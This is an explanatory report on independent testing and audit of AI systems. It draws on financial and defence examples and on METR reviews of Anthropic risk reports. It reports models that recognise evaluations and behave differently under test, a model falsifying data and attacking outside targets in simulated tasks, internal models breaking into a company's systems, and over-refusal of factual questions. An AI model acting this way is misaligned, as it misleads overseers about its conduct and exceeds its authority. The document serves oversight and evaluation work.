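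Time limits what a challenger can do. The EU code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A longer period adds delay, and the developer may change the model in the meantime and release a version that nobody outside has tested.

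### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, mainly through black-box access, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
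| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, decision records and staff | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company's ability tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rule for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access to all models, and any record or employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
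| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

An audit's level describes how far readers can rely on its conclusion, so an AAL-2 audit could still find that a company's safeguards are poor. An AAL-1 auditor can detect obvious dangers and glaring gaps between policy and documents, but would miss deliberate concealment. An AAL-2 auditor sees more, but could still miss an undisclosed training run.

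In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year if companies invested in it. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. The researchers thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were unsure of both dates. One obstacle is that auditors can't yet reliably account for all of a company's computing power. Embedded assessments let outsiders see more but don't remove this obstacle.

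Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper two levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-4 is for cases such as an arms-control treaty, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

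Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and a challenger runs *n* independent tests on cases typical of its real use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean result rules out any failure rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies it to tests in which people try to make AI models produce harmful output. The last column below uses the size of AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests.

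| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Chance that 520 tests come back clean at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

A chatbot that answers a million questions a day and fails on 1 in 10,000 will fail about 100 times a day, yet it would probably pass all 520 tests. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures. If an expert needs three minutes to grade each answer, that is 1,500 hours of work. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 tests.

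Kaur uses the same arithmetic to defend benchmarks against people who call them worthless. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. After 520 clean tests, the chance that it has the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the chance falls only to about 44%. Benchmarks of this size are therefore useful for common harms but tell us almost nothing about very rare ones.

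Better tests can reduce the number needed. If an expert team's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. In Kaur's comparison, about 4,400 ordinary prompts would provide the same evidence if 1 in 1,000 answers were harmful. But the team has to establish the 90% figure by trying its methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never report how well their tests work on them.

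### Why a clean count can mislead

Tests are often not fully independent of one another. If a benchmark contains 25 rewordings of each request, a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's formula divides the number of tests by 3.4 to get the effective number. The 30,000 clean tests would then count as roughly 8,800 and support a rate of about 1 in 2,900.

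Trials are harder to count in tests of agents, because each action depends on the ones before it. An expert who sends an agent a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines results that AI companies had reported as zero or close to it. OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither count can simply be used as *n* in the formula.

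A software update can force a hospital to start collecting results again. A hospital that checks 100 letters a day needs 300 days to collect 30,000 results. If the supplier updates the referral agent every month, it will have replaced the agent about ten times by then. The hospital can combine results from different versions only if it has good reason to believe the updates didn't affect the agent's errors.

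The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that developers often already have test cases that don't follow the pattern of real conditions. Kaur found that prompts in two popular safety benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real questions to chatbots. Most of those questions came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send.

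An average can hide a bad result for a particular group. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on the laser sensors that vehicles use to detect objects, applies the minimum number of tests to each condition separately. A hospital that wanted to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 for each of five patient groups would need about 150,000 tests in total, all without a failure. Averages are even less reliable when people attack the system, because if only one prompt in a billion defeats a safeguard, someone who finds it can use it every time and publish it.

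### What can carry the argument instead

Kaur concludes that when a failure is too rare for any practical benchmark to measure, developers should rely on other evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. Design analysis can sometimes make testing for a failure almost unnecessary. If the referral agent's account has no permission to delete records, the challenger can check the permissions instead of running 30,000 tests to see whether the agent deletes one.

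Several safeguards together can support a stronger claim than any one of them, but they may fail on the same cases. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will both fail in 1 case in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but could both fail in as many as 1 in 100 if they are not. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, allows for the higher figure unless there is evidence of independence.

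Cases from monitoring after release are typical by definition, but an error may harm some patients before anyone finds it. The hospital could reduce that harm by limiting use: start with one clinic, have a doctor reread every letter the agent marks routine, and expand only as clean results accumulate. These measures need testing too, but showing that doctors catch nine out of ten planted errors takes far fewer cases than showing that the agent almost never makes an error.

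### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can recognise that they are being tested and may then behave better than they would in real use. Apollo Research couldn't rule out that this partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rate, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

The problem is clearer in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo had three days to test the model. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the rule of three, those runs would put the rate for that task below about 1 in 6,700. But in Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. Because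 of this and the short testing period, Apollo said the low rates were not substantial evidence about whether the model was well behaved.

More runs would not have solved this, because if a model follows one policy whenever it detects a test, thousands of runs mostly measure that same policy.

A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the network might be fake, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected the model's actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly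 believes are simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones.

OpenAI had the same difficulty with its own tests. It replayed 54,218 past tasks from its staff and found 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases. This check is useful, but it excludes only tasks where a model put its awareness into words, and OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over what it writes in its reasoning.

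When OpenAI launched Astra, it announced that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns in the system card that a score of 0% in a test like this doesn't show that the model would respect every limit in real use.

A model can recognize an outside challenger's tests as easily as the developer's, but deeper access may help. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic searched the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, for signs that it was aware of being tested but hadn't said so. Anthropic then studied the effect of suppressing those signals. An outsider would need white-box access to repeat this.

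### Is deep access too dangerous?

AI companies have good reasons to be careful about what they share with outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that an outsider can use a model's word probabilities to work out parts of its design, and that notes on how to defeat its safeguards would help criminals if they leaked. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another.

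Such a leak has happened before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recounts this case but still argues against blanket restrictions. The report, for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which develops frontier AI, supported the project.

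They argue that each kind of access creates its own risks, which companies can control separately. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates a risk as high if the access is a main route for an attack that would otherwise be much harder, medium if it makes the attack noticeably easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. This table shows part of the matrix:

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
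|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and seeing outputs | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | High |

The ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall. Many evaluators don't need that ability, so a company can let them read activations without letting them alter the model. Even simple queries carry a high risk rating for bypassing safeguards, but customers will be able to send them as soon as the product is on sale, so refusing them to an evaluator a month earlier protects little.

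Hurel and colleagues match each risk with precautions. To prevent theft, a company can keep the weights in a secure environment from which nobody can export them. Evaluators' accounts can expire automatically, so that neither they nor anyone who steals their passwords can use the accounts after the work ends. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches.

This is a good answer to the claim that deep access is always too dangerous, but it doesn't show that any particular arrangement is safe. The ratings are expert judgements, which the researchers call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings also cover only how much an attacker would gain from the access, not how likely an evaluator is to misuse it. Some of the technology is also immature. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that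 protects both the model and the tests, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions as a precaution, but this can weaken the challenge because it would show the developer what the tests contain. Brundage and colleagues want to keep developers from watching, so that they can't tune their models to the tests. A third party could keep the logs and open them only if someone suspects a breach.

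### Matching depth to the claim

Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step change or when the release decision depends on the result. This is a convenient starting point, but the size of an update is only a rough guide, because a small update can come with a very strong claim, such as that the model will never help anyone make a weapon. It is safer to start from the claim and ask what evidence could support it.

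| Claim | Depth that can support it |
|---|---|
| The model can do something dangerous | Black-box access and one success that others can reproduce |
| The agent misjudges fewer than 1 in 100 of this hospital's urgent letters | Black-box access and about 300 independent urgent letters with no errors |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability, even if someone retrains it | Fine-tuning by skilled testers over several weeks, with methods that work on a model known to have the ability |
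| The system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases | About 30,000 clean, typical tests of an unchanged system, or a case built on design analysis, monitoring and limits on use |
| The company followed its release rules | Decision records, test logs and staff interviews |
| The company has no large undisclosed training run | A full account of its computing power and continuous monitoring, which isn't yet feasible |

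If the challenger can't test deeply enough, the claim has to be weaker. A hospital that can test only 300 urgent letters can claim an error rate below 1 in 100 if the agent gets them all right. If the hospital receives 5,000 urgent letters a year, the agent could still wrongly mark almost 50 patients' referrals as routine, so a doctor should keep rereading the letters it marks as routine until the hospital has more results.

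## What power must the challenger have?

A challenger can test a system well and still have no effect on whether it is launched. Suppose the hospital's challenger plants 50 dangerous errors in a trial of the referral agent, and the nurses miss 12, when the hospital had agreed to tolerate five. If the challenger can only submit a report, the project's manager can launch the agent anyway.

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve expects challengers to have enough standing and influence to get changes made, but it doesn't list the powers they need. The six main powers are shown here roughly from weakest to strongest.

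| Power | What it forces | How a developer can still avoid the change |
|---|---|---|
| To comment | Nothing | Ignore the comment |
| To get a written answer | A reason, with someone's name on it | Give a poor reason |
| To attach conditions | Repairs, or limits on use, as the price of approval | Promise the repair and never finish it |
| To escalate | A decision by someone more senior | Rely on a boss who also wants the launch |
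| To publish | Scrutiny by customers, regulators or the public | Dispute the finding, or delay its release |
| To block use | The system stays off | Replace the challenger, or relabel the system so that it needs no review |

The right to a written answer takes almost no effort to grant and is more useful than it looks. A manager who has to sign the sentence "we accept that nurses will miss a quarter of dangerous errors" may decide to fix the screen instead. Publication matters most when the people at risk are outside the organisation, because they can't attend its meetings. At AI companies, how much an outside evaluator may publish often depends on the contract.

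The challenger's powers have no fixed order of strength. A veto is worth little if the developer can dismiss whoever uses it, which is one reason financial independence matters. A challenger who can't block anything but can write directly to a regulator may have more influence than one with such a veto.

### JPMorgan's "London Whale"

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The Chief Investment Office, which managed the bank's own investments, held these contracts in a portfolio run from London. Other traders called the man who made the trades the London Whale because his positions were so large.

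The portfolio had made about $2 billion between 2007 and 2011, with a profit every year, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides on the bank's internal review. The portfolio grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion three months later, according to a summary of positions in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

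The bank limited such risks partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad but not extraordinary day. In January 2012 the growing portfolio helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit. The bank's rules required a unit over its limit to start cutting its exposure immediately, unless everyone who had set or received the limit agreed to a one-off exception.

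A new VaR model offered an easier way to get back under the limit. The investment office had developed the model itself between August and November 2011, and the bank's independent Model Review Group was still examining it. In an internal email in late January, a bank employee estimated that the new method would cut the office's VaR from more than $115 million to about $76 million, and wrote, "Limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday." Senior managers also temporarily raised the bank-wide limit because they expected the new model to show less risk.

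The reviewers knew that people were waiting. In another January email among the Senate exhibits, the sender told the recipient to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR" (QR was the bank's quantitative research team). A year later, the bank's final report found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried as a result and might have been more willing to overlook problems.

The reviewers had noticed at least one serious problem. Staff calculated the VaR by hand in a series of spreadsheets, a process the reviewers described as error-prone. They still approved the model in late January, and the bank never automated the calculation.

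One of the spreadsheets measured how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates, when it should have divided by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation is 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. The spreadsheet would have given 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error halved every movement and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

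The losses prompted a closer look, and in early May the bank found the errors and went back to the old model. The office had stopped most of its trading on 23 March, but by then it had built nearly all the positions.

The model was only one cause of the loss. JPMorgan Chase also blamed poor trading decisions, limits that were too broad to restrain this portfolio, and risk managers in the investment office who were "not forceful in challenging front office" staff. The bank had expected a lower VaR even from a correctly built model, so the breach might have disappeared without the spreadsheet error. But if the reviewers had withheld approval until someone checked the spreadsheets, the traders would have had to cut their positions or ask named people for an exception. They would have faced that choice in January, when the portfolio was probably still much smaller than it became.

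The reviewers could have rejected the model, but they chose to approve it with a known problem. Their review had focused on the method and on test results that the investment office supplied. They also relied on the office to run the old and new models side by side and make sure the new one worked reliably, and nobody outside the office checked whether it had done so.

The bank's reforms dealt with several of these weaknesses. The Model Review Group had to analyse results independently, examine the systems a model runs on and sign off on repairs after launch. A new team would look at how people used approved models, and disagreements could go up to a risk committee. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the US securities regulator, adds that directors would get regular reports on model approvals. The board's risk committee also had to approve the hiring or firing of the chief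 risk officer, which makes it harder for a chief executive to remove a difficult one.

Much of this account comes from the bank's investigation of itself, led by one of its most senior executives. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, noted that the investigators reached the same conclusions about the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, that he had already reached about himself. A committee with its own lawyer and expert adviser agreed with the substance of the report, but its members were directors of the bank. The emails are better evidence of the pressure on the reviewers, because the people who wrote them in January weren't yet explaining a loss.

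### The Pentagon's test office

The US Department of Defense gives its independent tester a different kind of power. While a weapon is in development, the programme office and its contractors test whether it meets its specification and fix what doesn't work. Later, ordinary troops use it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee these later trials. By law, the director may advise on the developmental tests but may not take responsibility for them.

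The director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and sends Congress an annual report, to which the Secretary may add comments. The director must approve the operational test plan for each major weapon before testing begins. The weapon can't normally move from limited to full production until the director has told the Secretary and Congress whether the test was adequate and whether it is effective and suitable for combat.

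The law requires only a report, so the department can still buy a weapon that the director concludes doesn't work, but Congress will know and can ask why or withhold the money. JPMorgan's reviewers, by contrast, could refuse approval but reported only within the bank.

The F-35 fighter shows the limits of this power. Its final operational tests needed a simulator that was years late, so the director couldn't finish the report, and the department didn't approve full production until March 2024. By then the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had delivered nearly 1,000 of the aircraft in what was labeled low-rate production. The wait for the report delayed a formal milestone but not most of its practical consequences. A company could do the same with an AI system by calling its launch a pilot and letting it grow to a million users.

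In late May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from more than 90 to 46. He said an internal review had found that some of its functions were redundant or not required by law, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services have their own operational test agencies, so some of the office's work did overlap with theirs.

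Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless. He argued that so small an office might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly, and he suspected that Hegseth objected to some of its recent oversight decisions. The workload partly supports his first argument. The office oversaw more than 200 programmes. If that number held, each staff member would cover more than four programmes instead of about two. Some staff handle administration, so the analysts' load is heavier than that. The services' agencies can't fully replace the analysts, because they answer to the services that want the weapons.

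The office entered 2026 with the same core legal duties but with its staff capped at about half the former number. The law requires that the director have enough staff to do the job, but it sets no minimum. A Secretary can't cancel the director's reports to Congress without a change in the law, but he can leave the office with too few people to write thorough ones. Anyone who sets up a challenger by law or contract should therefore protect its budget and staff as well as its right to report.

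### Using a model before validation is finished

Blocking every system until the challenger has finished would sometimes do more harm than good. A bank may need a new model within days because a sudden recession has made the old one useless. SR 26-2 lets the bank use the new model before validation is complete, with precautions such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. The Federal Reserve also expects the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, and to tell the relevant people about those limitations.

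It doesn't say how long this may go on or who has to agree. The full 2011 guidance was firmer on both points. It called for control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use, and treated exceptions to normal validation as temporary, with timelines for finishing the work. Those provisions are worth keeping in a bank's own policy now that supervisors no longer ask for them, because an exception without an end date can easily become permanent.

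The bank's credit model shows why the date matters. Suppose it has a flaw that would cost $30 million over two years of full use, or about $290,000 a week. If validation takes six more weeks and the bank uses the model for all its loans in the meantime, it could lose about $1.7 million. If it uses the model for only a tenth of its loans, it could lose about $170,000. But if the validators keep getting other work and validation takes a year with the model in full use, the bank could lose $15 million.

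For a model like this, sensible limits before validation would be:

- a cap on the number and size of the loans it may decide
- a loan officer's review of every rejection, since the bank will never see how rejected applicants would have repaid
- a result that stops its use at once, such as early missed payments at twice the predicted rate
- an old model or a manual process that staff can go back to the same day
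- an end date, after which permission lapses unless someone senior renews it in writing

The last limit rightly puts the burden on the model's owner, who has to explain why the work isn't finished when permission lapses. If permission continued until somebody withdrew it, a busy validator would have to argue for stopping the model.

The limits also have to be independent of the model. JPMorgan's managers raised the bank-wide limit because they expected a new model to produce lower risk estimates, so they relied on the model to justify relaxing a control that was supposed to constrain it. A cap on the portfolio's size would have applied regardless of the VaR model's estimates.

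### The case against a veto

Many developers would accept all of this but still object to a challenger who can block a system, first because of the delay. A challenger who approves a bad system will get some of the blame, but hardly anyone notices a good system that arrives six months late, so a cautious challenger will keep asking for more tests. Suppose a challenger reviews 20 systems, one of which has a serious flaw. If they block all 20 until they feel certain, they delay 19 useful systems, some of which might have been helping patients.

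They also object that a veto blurs responsibility. If the challenger must approve a system, the manager responsible for it can point to that approval, while the challenger can say it checked only what the manager provided. The manager may also test less carefully, expecting the challenger to catch any mistakes. And a challenger who helps decide when to launch has a stake in the decision, so it may be slow to admit that the decision was wrong.

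Both complaints are reasonable, and the London Whale case adds a third. Refusing approval is so drastic that reviewers may not dare to do it, especially when important people are waiting. They may do more good with a lesser power that they use every week.

The usual reply is to let the owner keep the decision but make overriding the challenger uncomfortable. The owner may launch despite an open finding, but has to sign a written record of the finding, why they are going ahead and what they will do if the challenger turns out to be right. A copy goes to someone senior to both the owner and the challenger. The challenger can then work quickly, because a finding no longer has to stop the project, and nobody can later claim that the challenger made the decision.

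A signature matters only if the person who signs is held accountable for it. JPMorgan took back about two years' pay from each of the London managers responsible for the portfolio, and the board cut Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, half his pay for the year before. These penalties held people accountable, but they came after the bank had lost the money, and a manager who expects to leave before any penalty comes won't worry much about it.

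Records can also become routine. JPMorgan's managers formally approved the higher limit in January 2012, but their approval gave little protection because it relied on the investment office's own forecast. The record of an override should therefore include the challenger's objection in the challenger's own words, so that readers see more than the owner's case. Senior managers should also review overrides as a group from time to time. A single override may be good judgement, but a department that has overridden nine of its last ten findings is no longer taking challenge seriously.

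The reply is weaker when the harm would fall on patients, rejected applicants or the public, since the owner can accept a risk that other people will bear. When the harm would be severe and irreversible, the challenger should be able to put a system on hold. Only a senior manager who isn't responsible for the launch, and whose bonus doesn't depend on it, should be able to lift the hold. A deadline of, say, ten working days for that decision would keep the delay short.

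### A minimum procedure for findings

Most findings don't require a veto or a hold, only someone to fix the problem and someone else to check the fix. The Federal Reserve notes that good documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions, but leaves the details to the bank. The table applies a minimum version of this tracking to the nurses who missed 12 of the 50 planted errors, again with invented details.

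| Step | Rule | The hospital's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The challenger rates each finding by the harm it could do. Critical findings stop use, major ones limit it, and minor ones do neither | Critical, because a missed error could delay a cancer diagnosis by months |
| Owner | One named person with the money and authority to fix it | The head of outpatient services, not the supplier's support desk |
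| Deadline | A date agreed when the finding is opened, with the stop or the limits in force until the repair passes its retest | Six weeks, during which the hospital doesn't use the agent |
| Retest | The challenger repeats the test on new cases | 50 new errors, after the supplier has put the original letter next to each summary |
| Escalation | A missed deadline or a dispute goes automatically to someone more senior | The medical director, within five working days |
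| Remaining risk | Someone senior accepts in writing what the repair leaves, until a set date | The medical director, for six months or until the supplier changes the model |

The challenger's severity rating should stand during a dispute. Otherwise an owner can dispute a critical finding and treat it as minor until after the launch. The owner can appeal to the medical director, who may lower the rating but has to give a reason.

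The retest needs to use new errors, because a repair designed around 12 known errors may catch those 12 and little else. The challenger should also run the retest, or at least watch it. At JPMorgan, the reviewers left much of the testing to the office that wanted the model approved.

Suppose the nurses miss three of the 50 new errors. That is within the limit of five, so the hospital can close the finding, but some risk remains. If the agent makes 50 dangerous errors a year, about three will get past the nurses. With only 50 test cases, their true miss rate could be as high as 15%, which would mean seven or eight a year. The medical director should sign a statement that includes these numbers, rather than just "residual risk is low", so that people can check it six months later against what happened to the patients.

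## How well does independent challenge work at frontier AI developers?

Outside evaluators have found weak arguments in frontier AI developers' safety reports, and since autumn 2026 some have gained much deeper access to Anthropic and OpenAI. But the developers still choose the evaluators, control what they see and can remove some of what they write, and no evaluator can stop a release.

### From finished models to work inside the company

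Until recently, outsiders mostly had black-box access to a nearly finished model shortly before its release. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, though that confidence depended on the answers being true.

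Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the final version of a model isn't enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, so the model can do harm before any outsider sees it. Apollo now works as an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if companies accept this argument, but an incident in July 2026 supports it. Models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a test just before release would have come too late to prevent this.

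METR had already begun to examine whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. In its June progress report, METR (2026) favours regular assessments of this kind over tests tied to a single release.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge. By then, METR had spent three weeks at Anthropic and, with Redwood Research, six days at OpenAI. These pilots were small and narrow in scope.

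### When rivals tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a factual accuracy test, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more wrong answers. Which is better depends on whether a user would prefer no answer or a possibly wrong one, and a company that tests only its own models may not notice that it has chosen one over the other.

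A rival can supply expert staff, plenty of computing power and private tests that the developer hasn't tuned its models to pass. Its praise can also be unusually credible. Anthropic, for example, had no commercial reason to say that OpenAI's o3 behaved well. But a rival isn't neutral, because it gains customers if it finds faults and may hold back criticism when the other company is about to publish a report on the rival's models. Neither company is likely to let a competitor read its training records or interview its staff, so these tests can't show whether a developer follows its own safety rules. The two companies also use similar methods and may have the same blind spots.

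### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in published reports that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. The first, in October 2025, concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version would leave out. METR still had to assume that Anthropic answered its questions in good faith, and warned that its methods wouldn't work if a developer tried to game the review.

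In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low (METR, 2026). (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) But METR considered several of the supporting claims weak, partly because the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests. METR would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence nobody could have had before the release.

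In May METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk by automating research and development (R&D), finding that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support that conclusion. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR notes that Anthropic's finding on the models' abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and they had all agreed, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the report.

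The October 2026 review dealt with a harder claim, that the risk from misalignment was "low". Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document. The rating covered the models the company had on 15 July, including one unreleased model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also includes a review by Claude, which doesn't replace an outside check.

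Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

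They agreed because a model's aims matter less if it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic would then have to rely on the safeguards and training that METR found less convincing.

METR also wasn't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Suppose an assessment's result would be "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low, and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high should lower that only to about 14% after a "low" result.

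Anthropic's public report left out some examples that METR saw in the internal version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could correct that impression only because it had seen the internal report. But it couldn't show readers the examples, so they have to trust its judgement.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review appeared on 20 October, more than three months after the date the rating applied to, so it could not affect any decision Anthropic had already made about using those models.

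| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Very low risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but several supporting claims were weak |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from automated R&D | The report didn't adequately support the claim |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment | Agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
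| November 2026 | Low risk from automated R&D | Agreed, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

### Deeper access, but less to show readers

METR had much deeper access for the November review, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters because an early warning helps only if the company recognises it.

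On the same day, METR published its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. The study reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

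This is a serious reason, because helping rivals move faster could itself increase the risk. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge it for themselves.

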